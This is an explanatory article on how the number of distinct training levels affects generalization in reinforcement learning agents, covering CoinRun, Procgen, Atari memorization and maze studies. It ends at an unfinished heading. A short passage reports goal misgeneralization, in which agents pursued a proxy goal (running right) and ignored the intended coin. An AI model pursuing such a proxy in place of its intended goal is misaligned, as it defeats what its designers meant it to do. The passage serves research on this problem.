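# How the number of distinct training environments affects generalization in reinforcement learning agents

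## Levels, training sets and the generalization gap

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to earn more of a numerical reward. Much of the research uses games, which have clear rules and a score and let agents practice as much as a computer can simulate. An agent trained on a few fixed levels often plays them almost perfectly but fails on the next one. Agents trained on more levels tend to do better on new ones. Since about 2018, researchers have tried to find out how much the number of levels matters and what it affects.

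### The basic terms in one game

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov et al., 2019) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent's character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin is at the far right. Fixed and moving obstacles lie between them, and touching one kills the character immediately. A round of play, called an episode, ends when the character dies or reaches the coin, or after 1,000 timesteps.

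The *state* is the full situation in the game at one moment, including the positions of the character, the obstacles and the coin, and how fast everything is moving. The agent receives only part of this, as a 64 by 64 pixel image centered on the character. Because a still image does not show speed, the designers painted the character's velocity into two small squares in the corner. An *action* is the agent's choice at each timestep, such as moving right or jumping. The *reward* is the number the game returns after each action. In CoinRun, it is zero except at the step when the character takes the coin.

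The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode. During training, later rewards usually count for a little less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Cobbe and colleagues set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0.999. A good player takes 50 to 500 timesteps to finish a CoinRun level, so a coin keeps about 95% of its value if the agent reaches it after 50 steps and about 61% after 500, which gives the agent a mild incentive to finish levels quickly. Researchers normally report returns without the discount, and because CoinRun gives a reward only once per level, the average return then amounts to the share of levels the agent finishes.

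A *policy* is the rule that turns each observation into a probability for every possible action. In all the work discussed here, the policy is a neural network, and training changes the network's weights to increase the expected return. Most of the experiments use Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). PPO alternates between playing with the current policy and optimizing it over several passes through the recorded play. To keep any one update from damaging the policy, it removes the benefit of shifting an action's probability by more than a set fraction, which was 20% in the setting that scored best in the original tests. In the CoinRun experiments, each round of play covered about 65,000 timesteps, and a full training run took roughly 3,900 rounds.

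### Levels, seeds and environments

A *level* is one specific instance of a game, with its own layout and obstacles. CoinRun's levels come from *procedural generation*, in which an algorithm builds each level from a number called the seed. The generator first picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, then decides how many sections the level has, how long and high each one is, and how often obstacles appear. The same seed always gives the same level. There are $2^{32}$ seeds, a little over four billion, so the supply of levels is practically unlimited. *DiscoGen* (2026) describes other procedurally generated environments, which range from grid mazes to physics simulators and three-dimensional worlds.

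The *environment* is the game program that produces the levels, and the *training set of levels* is the finite set of $N$ levels the agent can train on. Each training episode uses one of these levels, picked at random. Testing is *zero-shot*, meaning that the agent plays levels outside the training set without learning from them. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, made this a standard protocol for Procgen, a suite of 16 generated games that includes CoinRun. They recommended 500 training levels per game, or 200 in an easier setting that needs less computation. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) still uses this protocol, training on seeds 0 to 199 and testing on an endless stream of levels from seed 200 onward.

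*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) generalizes this. It calls the seed the "context", which stays the same throughout an episode and determines everything about the level except the available actions. The agent usually cannot see the context, but it can still recognize a familiar level by its opening image and replay whatever worked there before.

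Papers use the word "environment" differently, which can mislead readers. The CoinRun paper calls its levels "training environments". Recent work on language-model agents, which operate software and tools through text, uses the word for something larger. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes adding tasks within a fixed environment, which changes what the agent should achieve, from adding environments, which changes the interaction itself, such as the available actions or the feedback. A claim about ten thousand environments may therefore refer to ten thousand mazes from one generator or ten thousand programs that work differently.

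### The generalization gap

The *generalization gap* is the agent's average return on its training levels minus its expected return over all the levels the generator can produce. Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, write it in essentially this way, with $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_N$ for the training levels, $p$ for the distribution they come from, and $R_\theta(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$:

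$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_{\theta_i}(\pi) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p}\left[R_\theta(\pi)\right]$$

For a policy chosen before the training levels were sampled, the two terms would be equal on average. The gap arises because training fits the policy to those particular $N$ levels. Nobody can compute the second term exactly, so researchers estimate it by having the agent play many unseen levels. The CoinRun experiments used 10,000 episodes for each estimate, which reduced the sampling error to about half a percentage point. With 100 training levels, the first agents in those experiments finished 99% of the training levels and 67% of new ones, a gap of about 33 points.

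Theory gives some reason to expect the gap to shrink as $N$ grows. Garcin, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning*, work from this bound:

$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) \le \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{N}\, I}$$

Here $D$ sets the scale of the returns, which are at most $D/2$ in absolute value. $I$ is the mutual information between the policy and the identity of the training levels, which is roughly how much an observer could infer about which level the agent is in by watching it play. If the agent's behavior depends on nothing peculiar to individual levels, $I$ is zero and so is the gap. If the agent recognizes every level, $I$ reaches its maximum, which is $\ln N$ when training picks levels uniformly. Even then, the bound falls as $N$ rises. For a score between 0 and 1, it is about 0.61 for 100 levels and 0.09 for 10,000.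 The bound is loose, so it can't be used to determine how many levels a given game requires.

A small generalization gap does not imply a good agent. Kirk and colleagues point out that a policy acting at random will probably have a gap of zero, since it does equally badly everywhere. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, measured random play on the same levels as the trained agents. In the easy version of CoinRun, where the coin is worth 10, random play averages about 3.3 on new levels. Keshari's agents, after a short training run on 200 levels, averaged 5.7 on new levels with a gap of just 0.02. By this measure they generalized almost perfectly, but they finished fewer than six levels in ten, compared with about three for random play. How the agent picks its actions at test time can matter just as much. In the Procgen game Miner, Keshari's trained networks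 averaged 5.93 on new levels when they sampled actions from their probabilities and 0.60 when they always took the likeliest action, compared with 1.17 for random play.

Irpan and Song also require that a single policy be able to play all the levels optimally. CoinRun seems to meet this condition. If levels instead differed in the strength of gravity and the agent had no way to tell, the best jump would vary from level to level, and an agent without memory could not be optimal on all of them however many it trained on. Part of any poor performance on new levels would then come from missing information rather than memorization.

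The training score alone is not enough, because it can be excellent when the agent has learned very little. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues showed this by giving agents the same Procgen levels in the same order in every episode, roughly as an Atari game does. In most of the games, the agents became competent over the first several levels, which the researchers call "an illusion of meaningful progress". When the levels were put in random order, the agents proved to have learned almost nothing about the game at large. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained agents on between 10 and 10,000 mazes. The agents reached the maximum training reward whatever the size of the set, but their scores on unseen mazes differed widely. The same concern applies outside games. In an example from Kirk and colleagues, each patient a medical system treats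 corresponds to a level, and the system is of little use if it succeeds only with the patients in its training data.

### Levels, timesteps and replays

It is easy to confuse the number of distinct levels with the amount of practice. Suppose an agent trains for $T$ timesteps in total and an episode lasts $\ell$ steps on average. It then plays $T/\ell$ episodes, and each of its $N$ levels comes up about $T/(N\ell)$ times. The CoinRun agents all trained for 256 million timesteps, and OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, the company's announcement of the game, puts the average episode at 100 steps. That gives these rough figures:

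| Distinct levels | Total timesteps | Replays of each level |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 256 million | 25,600 |
| 1,000 | 256 million | 2,560 |
| 4,000 | 256 million | 640 |
| 16,000 | 256 million | 160 |
| Unrestricted | 256 million | 1 |

The announcement's estimate of "thousands to millions" of replays per level is too high, since its own figures give about 26,000 at most. The agent in the last row played about two million levels, once each.

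The middle column is constant by design. An agent trained on 16,000 levels got the same total practice as one trained on 100, spread over more levels, so if it does better on new levels, the variety must be responsible.

The reverse experiment is to keep the levels fixed and train for longer. Keshari trained agents on 200 levels of Heist, a Procgen maze game, for 8 million timesteps and, in separate runs, for 25 million. The average score on the training levels rose from 4.4 to 6.9. On new levels it went from 2.9 to 3.0, which is no better than random play. The longer runs also used more parallel copies of the game, so they don't isolate the effect of training length, but nearly all the improvement was on the training levels.

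Work on language-model agents now makes similar distinctions. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies the number of environments, tasks or trajectories (recorded attempts) while holding the other two fixed.

### New levels and changed levels

A new seed for CoinRun's generator produces a level the agent has never seen, but the coin is still at the far right. The formula for the gap covers levels like these, which come from the same distribution as the training set. Altering the generator changes that distribution. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels where it was placed at random. Irpan and Song call errors on new samples from the same distribution "out-of-sample" and errors on another distribution "out-of-distribution".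 A robot that trains in simulation and then works in a real building faces a changed distribution from the start.

The distinction limits what adding training levels can achieve. Even an agent trained on all of CoinRun's four billion seeds would never have met a coin in the middle of a level, because the original generator does not make such levels. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, their agents still ran competently to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin, a failure they call goal misgeneralization. The *intended goal*, meaning the one the training reward was given for, was to reach the coin. Running to the right was a *proxy goal*, which led to nearly the same behavior in training but different behavior once the coin moved.

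The number of training levels raises two questions: how many an agent needs to act competently in levels it has never met, and whether any number is enough to make it pursue the intended goal. Measuring the generalization gap helps answer the first question but can fail entirely to answer the second. On the original CoinRun levels, an agent that heads for the coin and an equally skilled agent that just runs right would both finish nearly every level, old or new, so both would have a gap close to zero.

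## Up to 2018: training and testing on the same game

Measuring a generalization gap requires levels the agent has never played, and for most of the 2010s researchers seldom set any aside. Their standard tests were games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, made these games available to learning programs and reported results on more than 55 of them. To encourage general methods, they tested the same algorithm on many games without giving it special knowledge of any. But researchers normally trained a separate agent for each game and scored it on that same game. Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018), in *Gotta Learn Fast*, described this as a tendency to "train on the test set".

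### High scores from memory

The original Atari console had no source of randomness. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues explain in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) that almost every game starts in the same state, and the same actions always lead to the same outcome. In this report's terms, an Atari game is close to a training set of one level. A program can score well by finding a good sequence of joystick moves and repeating it, without reacting to the screen.

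Machado and colleagues tested a program called the Brute. Roughly, it stores every sequence of actions and observations it has tried, along with the rewards that followed. Since nothing varies between attempts, one attempt is enough to learn exactly how much reward a sequence brings. The Brute then replays its best sequence, occasionally taking a random action to look for a better one. They compared it with DQN (deep Q-network), a well-known algorithm that trains a neural network to predict the future reward from each possible action. Each method played 50 million frames per game. The table also gives scores with "sticky actions", a form of noise explained below.

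| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky actions | DQN | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |

Without the noise, the Brute beat DQN in two of the five games. In an earlier comparison that used a different scoring method, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games. A high Atari score was therefore weak evidence that an agent could play the game in any general sense.

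### Random starts and sticky actions

Researchers knew about the problem and tried to fix it by adding randomness. One method made the agent do nothing for a random number of moves at the start of each episode. Another, which *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) applied to 49 Atari games, started the agent partway through a game that a person had played. Both methods change only how an episode starts. After that, the game is as predictable as before, so a program can memorize one sequence of moves for each starting point. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still do well.

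Machado and colleagues recommended sticky actions instead. At every frame, the game ignores the agent's new action and repeats the previous one with a fixed probability, which was 25% in their experiments. At that setting, about one new action in 64 is delayed by three or more frames. Sticky actions ruined the Brute's performance, because its memorized sequences soon fell out of step with the game, but hardly affected DQN's. The researchers concluded that sticky actions can distinguish brittle memorization from robust play.

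DQN agents generalized poorly to variations of the games they trained on. Many Atari cartridges include alternative modes of the same game, and in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) trained agents on the default mode and tested them on others. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, the agents scored about 31 in the default mode. They scored 15.8 in a mode where some cars speed up and slow down, about half the score of agents trained in that mode, and 0.2 in a mode with buses and heavier, faster traffic. Their scores in the busier modes rose early in training, then fell as they continued training on the default mode. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports similar failures in another Atari game, Amidar, after small and plausible changes.

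Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues showed why adding noise can fail to reveal this kind of specialization. A neural network chooses each action from what it currently observes, rather than replaying a fixed sequence. If a sticky action pushes the agent one square off its path, the new view is still similar to many it saw in training, and the agent steps back. The researchers tested an agent trained on 10 mazes. On one of those mazes, with 25% sticky actions, it was pushed off course twice and still collected the maximum reward, but on a new maze it spent the whole episode in its starting corner.

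Random starts were sometimes a better check. When the same agent began a familiar maze from a distant square, it achieved nothing. But on the simplest type of maze, agents that did badly on new mazes still averaged high scores on their training mazes under random starts, sticky actions or both. Adding the noise during training didn't prevent memorization either. It improved scores on new mazes a little, but agents could still learn a set of mazes with arbitrary rewards almost perfectly, which they could only have done by memorizing them. Both methods vary the agent's route through a level but not the level itself.

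### How many mazes an agent can memorize

The alternative was to keep some levels out of training. Whiteson and colleagues had proposed something similar in 2011, but it had not become standard practice. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues generated mazes from random seeds and reserved some seeds for testing. Each maze held two objects worth 1 point each, two worth −1 point each, and a key worth 0.1 that ended the episode. An agent that ran out of time after 200 steps lost 1 point. A perfect episode therefore earned 2.1 points, and an untrained agent could be expected to score below zero.

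To find out how much an agent could memorize, they also trained agents on mazes with scrambled rewards. Each object in a training maze had a 50% chance of having its reward reversed, so a diamond might be worth a point in one maze and cost a point in the next. The reversals stayed the same whenever that maze came up again. No general rule could predict them, and the agent could do well only by remembering individual mazes. The test mazes kept the normal rewards. These are the scores for the simplest mazes, which were empty rooms of 9 by 9 squares:

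| Training mazes | Normal rewards: training mazes | Normal rewards: new mazes | Scrambled rewards: training mazes | Scrambled rewards: new mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

Each figure is an average over the three agents, out of 20, that did best in training. With scrambled rewards, the agents memorized 1,000 mazes almost perfectly and still scored well above zero on 10,000. A larger network scored 1.6 on the 10,000.

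The agents with normal rewards used the same kinds of network, so they could presumably have memorized 1,000 mazes too. Yet after training on 1,000 normal mazes, they scored 2.0 on new ones. So an agent that can memorize its training set won't necessarily rely on memory alone.

The number of mazes needed also depended on the maze and the network. In 13 by 13 mazes with winding corridors, agents needed more than 1,000 training mazes to score nearly as well on new mazes as on the ones they had trained on. In the empty rooms, agents using a simpler type of network, without the built-in tendency to treat an object the same way wherever it appears, scored 1.6 on new mazes after training on 1,000. Cobbe and colleagues used mazes of up to 25 by 25 squares in which the agent saw only the 9 by 9 patch around it, and still found a sizeable gap between scores on training mazes and new ones with 20,000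 training mazes.

### Control tasks that need only a few seeds

In some tasks, a handful of training levels is enough for an agent to generalize. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) worked mostly with simulated physical tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart or throwing a ball into a box. The random seed set the starting conditions, including the position of the box. They trained agents on 1 to 100 seeds and tested them on 100 others. In the throwing task, where scores are negative and closer to zero is better, the average test score was −101 after training on one seed, −75 with two, −53 with five and −50 with 100.

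When they put five boxes in the scene and told the agent which one to aim for, even 100 seeds left a gap. In another task, the agent uncovered a picture of a handwritten digit one patch at a time and guessed the digit, and a gap remained after training on 10,000 pictures. The gap seems to depend on how much can differ from one level to the next, and levels with only a ball and one box can't differ much.

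To test memorization, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau divided the possible states of a task into three regions and, with a set probability, multiplied the reward in each region by a random number between −1 and 1, which stayed fixed for a given seed. An agent trained on one seed learned the distorted rewards. An agent trained on 100 seeds could not memorize them and learned the underlying task instead, except when every region was distorted and there was no true signal to learn. Agents memorized more in other experiments. The maze agents memorized 1,000 mazes, and in the digit task a larger network memorized random labels for all 10,000 training pictures.

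### Forty-seven levels of Sonic

The benchmark in *Gotta Learn Fast*, by Nichol and colleagues, used 58 levels from three commercial *Sonic the Hedgehog* games, 47 for training and 11 for testing. The test levels had new layouts but mostly contained objects and scenery that also appeared in the training levels. The agent could practice on each test level for a million timesteps, or about 18 hours of play, so the test was not zero-shot. The agent's score was its average over all that practice. Reaching the end of a level was worth 9,000 points, with up to 1,000 more for speed.

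| Method | Average score on the 11 test levels |
|---|---|
| PPO, no earlier training | 1,489 |
| JERK, a script that replays action sequences | 1,904 |
| Rainbow (an improved DQN), no earlier training | 2,749 |
| Rainbow, first trained on the 47 levels | 2,969 |
| PPO, first trained on the 47 levels | 3,128 |
| People | 7,438 |

Practicing on the training levels first doubled PPO's score on the test levels but added little to Rainbow's. Human players scored more than twice as much as any program, with only two hours on the training levels and one hour on each test level. PPO's test scores stopped improving after about 50 million timesteps on the training levels, though its training scores kept improving. Without practice on the test levels, PPO's scores on them barely improved after the first few million timesteps.

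JERK doesn't use the screen. It runs right, jumps at random, backs up when stuck, and replays its most rewarding sequences more and more often. It beat a PPO agent that had no earlier training, even though the benchmark included a mild version of sticky actions. Nichol and colleagues acknowledged that mastering a Sonic level takes some memorization. They didn't vary the number of training levels, so their results can't show whether 47 was too few or something else limited the agents.

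### Generated levels and levels made by people

In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) wrote a level generator for each of four simple arcade games. Each generator could produce at least $10^8$ different levels, and the agent got a new one every episode. Each game also came with five levels designed by people, which served as a separate test.

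In their version of *Zelda*, the player has to find a key and leave through a door. Agents trained on a single human-made level scored about 7 out of 8 on it and did worse than random play on most of the others. Agents trained on an unlimited supply of the hardest generated levels averaged 3.6 out of a possible 6.9 on new generated levels, while agents trained on four of the human-made levels scored 2.4. On the fifth human-made level, the agents trained on the other four scored 1.9 out of 8, and those trained on generated levels scored −0.6, which is below random play. This is only one test level, but on it the kind of training level mattered more than the number.

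The contrast was sharper in Frogs, a version of *Frogger*. Agents learned nothing when they started on the hardest generated levels. When the generator began with easy levels, then raised the difficulty slightly after each win and lowered it after each loss, agents won 57% of the hardest generated levels but none of the human-made ones. In Solarfox, a game about collecting gems, an agent trained on generated levels did about as well on most of the human-made levels as on generated ones, though this result comes from a single training run.

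Justesen and colleagues compared the layouts of the human-made and generated levels to see whether resemblance explained these differences. The human-made Solarfox levels fell within groups that the generator also produced. One human-made Frogs level had a river along the starting row, which the Frogs generator never makes. The other four had layouts close to some of the generated ones, but the agents failed on them too, and the researchers could not determine why. Training on generated levels helps to the extent that they resemble the test levels, but resemblance is hard to judge from layouts alone.

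Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, could control exactly how closely the test levels resembled the training levels, because levels differed only in a few physical quantities, such as the length of a pole or the strength of a motor. They drew new values from a set range for each of 15,000 training episodes. Averaged over six tasks, PPO succeeded in 78% of episodes when it trained and tested on one fixed setting, and in 71% when it trained and tested across the range. Their measure of performance on settings unlike those in training was 48%. The three figures fell more steeply, from 86% to 40% to 10%, on the task where a one-legged robot has to travel 20 meters.

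## 2018 to 2020: measuring how many levels an agent needs

Unlike the Sonic researchers, Cobbe and colleagues could generate as many levels as they liked. They trained CoinRun agents on sets of levels ranging from small enough to memorize to so large that agents performed equally well on new and familiar levels. A year later they repeated the experiment with 16 games. The often-quoted figure of 10,000 levels comes from these experiments, but the number needed depends heavily on the game and on how much generalization counts as enough.

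### CoinRun with 100 to 16,000 levels

Cobbe and colleagues trained nine agents that differed only in their training sets. Eight of the sets held between 100 and 16,000 levels, while the ninth agent got a new level every episode. Each agent trained for 256 million timesteps. The researchers ran the experiment five times and generated new training sets each time, so that the result would not depend on one unusually easy or varied set.

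They also ran it with two neural networks. The smaller one, Nature-CNN, comes from the DQN work on Atari and has three convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns. IMPALA-CNN is deeper and comes from a later training system called IMPALA. The table gives the percentage of levels the agents finished, averaged over the five runs.

| Training levels | Nature: training levels | Nature: new levels | IMPALA: training levels | IMPALA: new levels |
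|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 12,000 | 89.1 | 86.4 | 98.1 | 97.5 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks finished only about two-thirds of new levels, and an agent that can't see the game presumably finishes about half. When the researchers later added CoinRun to Procgen, they trained an agent with its view blanked out to find the score possible without seeing the game, and set the bottom of the CoinRun scale at 5 out of 10. The Procgen version of the game is slightly different, but a blind agent probably does about as well in both.

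With 16,000 training levels, the IMPALA agents' scores on new and familiar levels differed by no more than 0.3 points. The coin was always at the far right, so we can't tell from these scores which goal the agents had learned.

The two networks did equally well on new levels after training on 100 levels, but IMPALA did better when both trained on more. IMPALA agents trained on 2,000 levels even beat Nature agents trained on unlimited levels. Cobbe and colleagues wrote that substantial overfitting occurs below 4,000 levels and that some remains at 16,000. This fits the Nature agents, which still had a gap of 1.7 points between training and new levels at 16,000. The IMPALA agents' gap at that size was smaller than the usual difference between runs.

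Changing the training method can also raise the score an agent gets from a given number of levels, but in the experiments in the table, the researchers kept the method fixed and changed only the levels and the network.

The CoinRun experiment has had a partial repeat. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, wanted to know which objects on the screen a CoinRun agent responds to. They built their own network, with five convolutional layers, and trained their main agent for about 2 billion timesteps, eight times as long as Cobbe and colleagues had. They then trained agents on 100 to 100,000 levels, twice at each size, and tested each on 10,000 new levels:

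| Training levels | New levels finished, run 1 | New levels finished, run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61.8% | 64.1% |
| 300 | 67.0% | 67.6% |
| 1,000 | 74.9% | 73.5% |
| 3,000 | 89.9% | 90.4% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 97.4% |
| 30,000 | 98.7% | 98.9% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 99.4% |

All of these agents finished more than 99% of their training levels. With around 10,000 training levels, success on new levels was about 97% in both experiments. The results differed more at intermediate numbers of levels. With 1,000, agents in the later experiment finished 74% of new levels, while the earlier IMPALA agents finished 85%.

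### Mazes and scattered coins

Cobbe and colleagues then tried two other games to check that the overfitting was not specific to CoinRun. One was RandomMazes, where the agent sees only the patch of maze around it and has 500 timesteps to reach the goal. Because the agent has to remember where it has been, the researchers added an LSTM, a memory component, to the IMPALA network. They trained these agents for 256 million timesteps and averaged each result over three runs.

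| Training mazes | Training mazes solved | New mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92.1% | 68.1% |
| 4,000 | 92.9% | 77.8% |
| 16,000 | 99.2% | 87.5% |
| 32,000 | 98.6% | 93.1% |
| 64,000 | 98.6% | 97.7% |
| 256,000 | 99.0% | 99.2% |
| Unlimited | 98.8% | 99.4% |

The gap was still 5.6 points at 32,000 mazes and fell below one point only at 64,000. The IMPALA agents in CoinRun had reached that mark with 8,000 levels, an eighth as many, even though a maze is visually much plainer than a CoinRun level. The images don't seem to be the cause, since the researchers saw similar overfitting with smaller ones. They suspected the memory component, because an agent in a maze has to learn what to remember as well as what to do. They thought a different kind of memory might generalize better but left that question to later work.

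The other game, CoinRun-Platforms, scatters several coins over the platforms of a larger level. The agent has to explore, sometimes going back the way it came, and avoid moving monsters. Each coin is worth 1 point, and collecting them all earns another 9. The game is much harder than CoinRun, so each agent trained for 2 billion timesteps. The scores are again averages over three runs:

| Training levels | Score on training levels | Score on new levels |
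|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| 400 | 12.2 | 5.7 |
| 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| 6,400 | 11.7 | 11.4 |
| 25,600 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| 102,400 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| 409,600 | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| Unlimited | 16.0 | 15.9 |

The values in the right-hand column increase with the number of training levels, as in the other games. Surprisingly, the agents' scores on their own training levels (middle column) fell by a quarter between 100 and 1,600 levels, then rose by almost half between 1,600 and 409,600.

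### Why more levels can raise the training score

In supervised learning, where a network learns from labeled examples, training accuracy normally falls as the training set grows, because more examples are harder to fit. The Nature agents in CoinRun followed that pattern, with success on training levels dropping from 99% to 89%. The values in the CoinRun-Platforms column also fall in the first half, but they rise in the second.

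Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum, a sequence of training tasks that goes from easy to hard without anyone arranging it. Some randomly generated levels are far easier than others, and an untrained agent can reach coins in the easy ones by chance. From those coins it learns how to jump a gap or avoid a monster. If these skills also work in harder levels, the agent starts to reach coins there that it would never have found by chance, and it learns from those in turn.

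This works only if skills carry over from one training level to another. An agent that memorizes the right moves for one level can't use them in the next, so it has to learn each hard level from scratch. With 100 levels it can do that because it gets an enormous number of attempts at each, but with 1,600 it gets only a sixteenth as many. According to Cobbe and colleagues, a larger training set makes the agent more likely to learn skills that work across the whole set, which raises its score on that set. The score is probably lowest where there are too many levels to memorize thoroughly but too few to teach general skills, though they did not say this explicitly.

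They did not test the explanation directly, for instance by removing the easy levels from a large set. Several other results fit it, including the Frogs experiment by Justesen and colleagues, in which agents learned only with a deliberate curriculum.

Cobbe and colleagues later trained a separate agent on a single difficult level from each of eight Procgen games, including Maze, Ninja and CoinRun. An agent acting at random would almost never reach a reward in these levels. After 200 million timesteps, the average return was zero in all eight. They concluded that more diverse levels can make exploration, the search for actions that bring reward, less of an obstacle. Because they chose the levels for their difficulty, the result shows how badly an agent can get stuck without easier levels to learn from, but not how often that happens.

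The CoinRun-Platforms agents had also not finished learning. With unlimited levels, the score plateaued at about 20 after roughly 6 billion timesteps, three times as long as the agents in the table trained. Part of the rise may therefore reflect faster learning. With more training, an agent with 1,600 levels might have partly caught up on its training levels, though probably by memorizing them.

### Sixteen games

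CoinRun is a single, simple game. OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* (2019) said it was probably not representative of the challenges agents face, and announced a suite of 16 games. These include mazes, a side-scrolling shooter, a game about a fish that grows by eating smaller fish, and a version of *Frogger*. A seed determines each level's layout and artwork, and where and when objects appear. Nothing within a level is random, so the same actions always have the same result, and an agent could in principle memorize any level.

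For each game, Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, at the harder of two difficulty settings. They did four training runs on each set, each lasting 200 million timesteps. The agents overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many games, once the training set was large enough, adding more levels also raised the training score, as in CoinRun-Platforms.

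10,000 levels is toward the upper end of the range for the suite, not a typical value. Some games have almost no gap between scores on familiar and new levels. In BossFight, where the player's small ship fights a large one, average scores on both stayed between 8 and 12 at every size of training set, out of a maximum that the researchers put at 13. The platform games Ninja and Climber are at the other extreme. Andres, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) replotted the Procgen data for both games in *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* and concluded that minimizing the gap takes more than 10,000 levels.

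*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) reports exact scores for every game at one training-set size, 200 levels of each. Its PPO agents trained at the easier setting for 25 million timesteps, with ten runs per game. The table shows some of these results alongside the two ends of Procgen's official scale. The lower end is the score of an agent that cannot see the screen, and the upper end is roughly the best possible score.

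| Game | Without seeing the screen | Training levels | New levels | Top of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FruitBot | −1.5 | 28.8 | 26.2 | 32.4 |
| CoinRun | 5 | 9.4 | 8.6 | 10 |
| BossFight | 0.5 | 8.0 | 7.4 | 13 |
| Miner | 1.5 | 11.7 | 8.4 | 13 |
| Jumper | 3 | 8.3 | 5.9 | 10 |
| Maze | 5 | 9.1 | 5.5 | 10 |
| Heist | 3.5 | 7.1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Plunder | 4.5 | 6.1 | 5.2 | 30 |

In FruitBot, where a robot collects fruit and avoids everything else, 200 training levels were nearly enough for agents to generalize to new ones. In Maze, agents that had almost mastered their training levels did barely better on new ones than an agent that could not see. In Heist, a maze with colored locks and keys, they did worse on new levels than an agent that could not see.

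The differences probably come from what a seed changes. A new maze needs a new route, and learning 200 routes teaches an agent little about finding another. In BossFight, the seed sets the boss's health, the order of its attacks and the position of some meteors to hide behind, but dodging a shot is much the same whatever the order.

Plunder has a small gap for a different reason. Its agents had hardly learned to play, scoring 6.1 on training levels and 5.2 on new ones, on a scale from 4.5 to 30. Cobbe and colleagues saw the same thing in some games in their own experiments.

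Raileanu and Fergus also trained agents on sets of 200 to 10,000 levels, using 25 million timesteps for each set. In Maze and Plunder, the two games they discuss in most detail, scores on new levels rose with the number of training levels. The effect was in the same direction in the original Procgen experiments, which used eight times as many timesteps and a harder setting.

### The same levels in the same order

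In the fixed-order test by Cobbe and colleagues, every episode began on the same first level. An agent that finished a level moved on to the next one in the same fixed sequence, and the episode ended when it failed. The researchers used the easier setting to make the task manageable. The Procgen agents seemed to become competent but learned almost nothing about the games in general.

An agent that must finish each level to reach the next has an unlimited supply of levels in theory but sees very few in practice. If it finishes each level 90% of the time, it plays the first level in every episode but reaches the twentieth in only about 14% of them. The researchers reported that agents rarely got past the twentieth level. Most of their practice was on the first several levels, fewer than in the smallest training set of the main experiment, and they practiced those levels very unevenly.

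The sequence of levels never ran out, so the agent was limited by how many different levels it reached and by how its practice was spread over them. An agent can reach far fewer levels than a game contains.

### Why 500 levels became the standard

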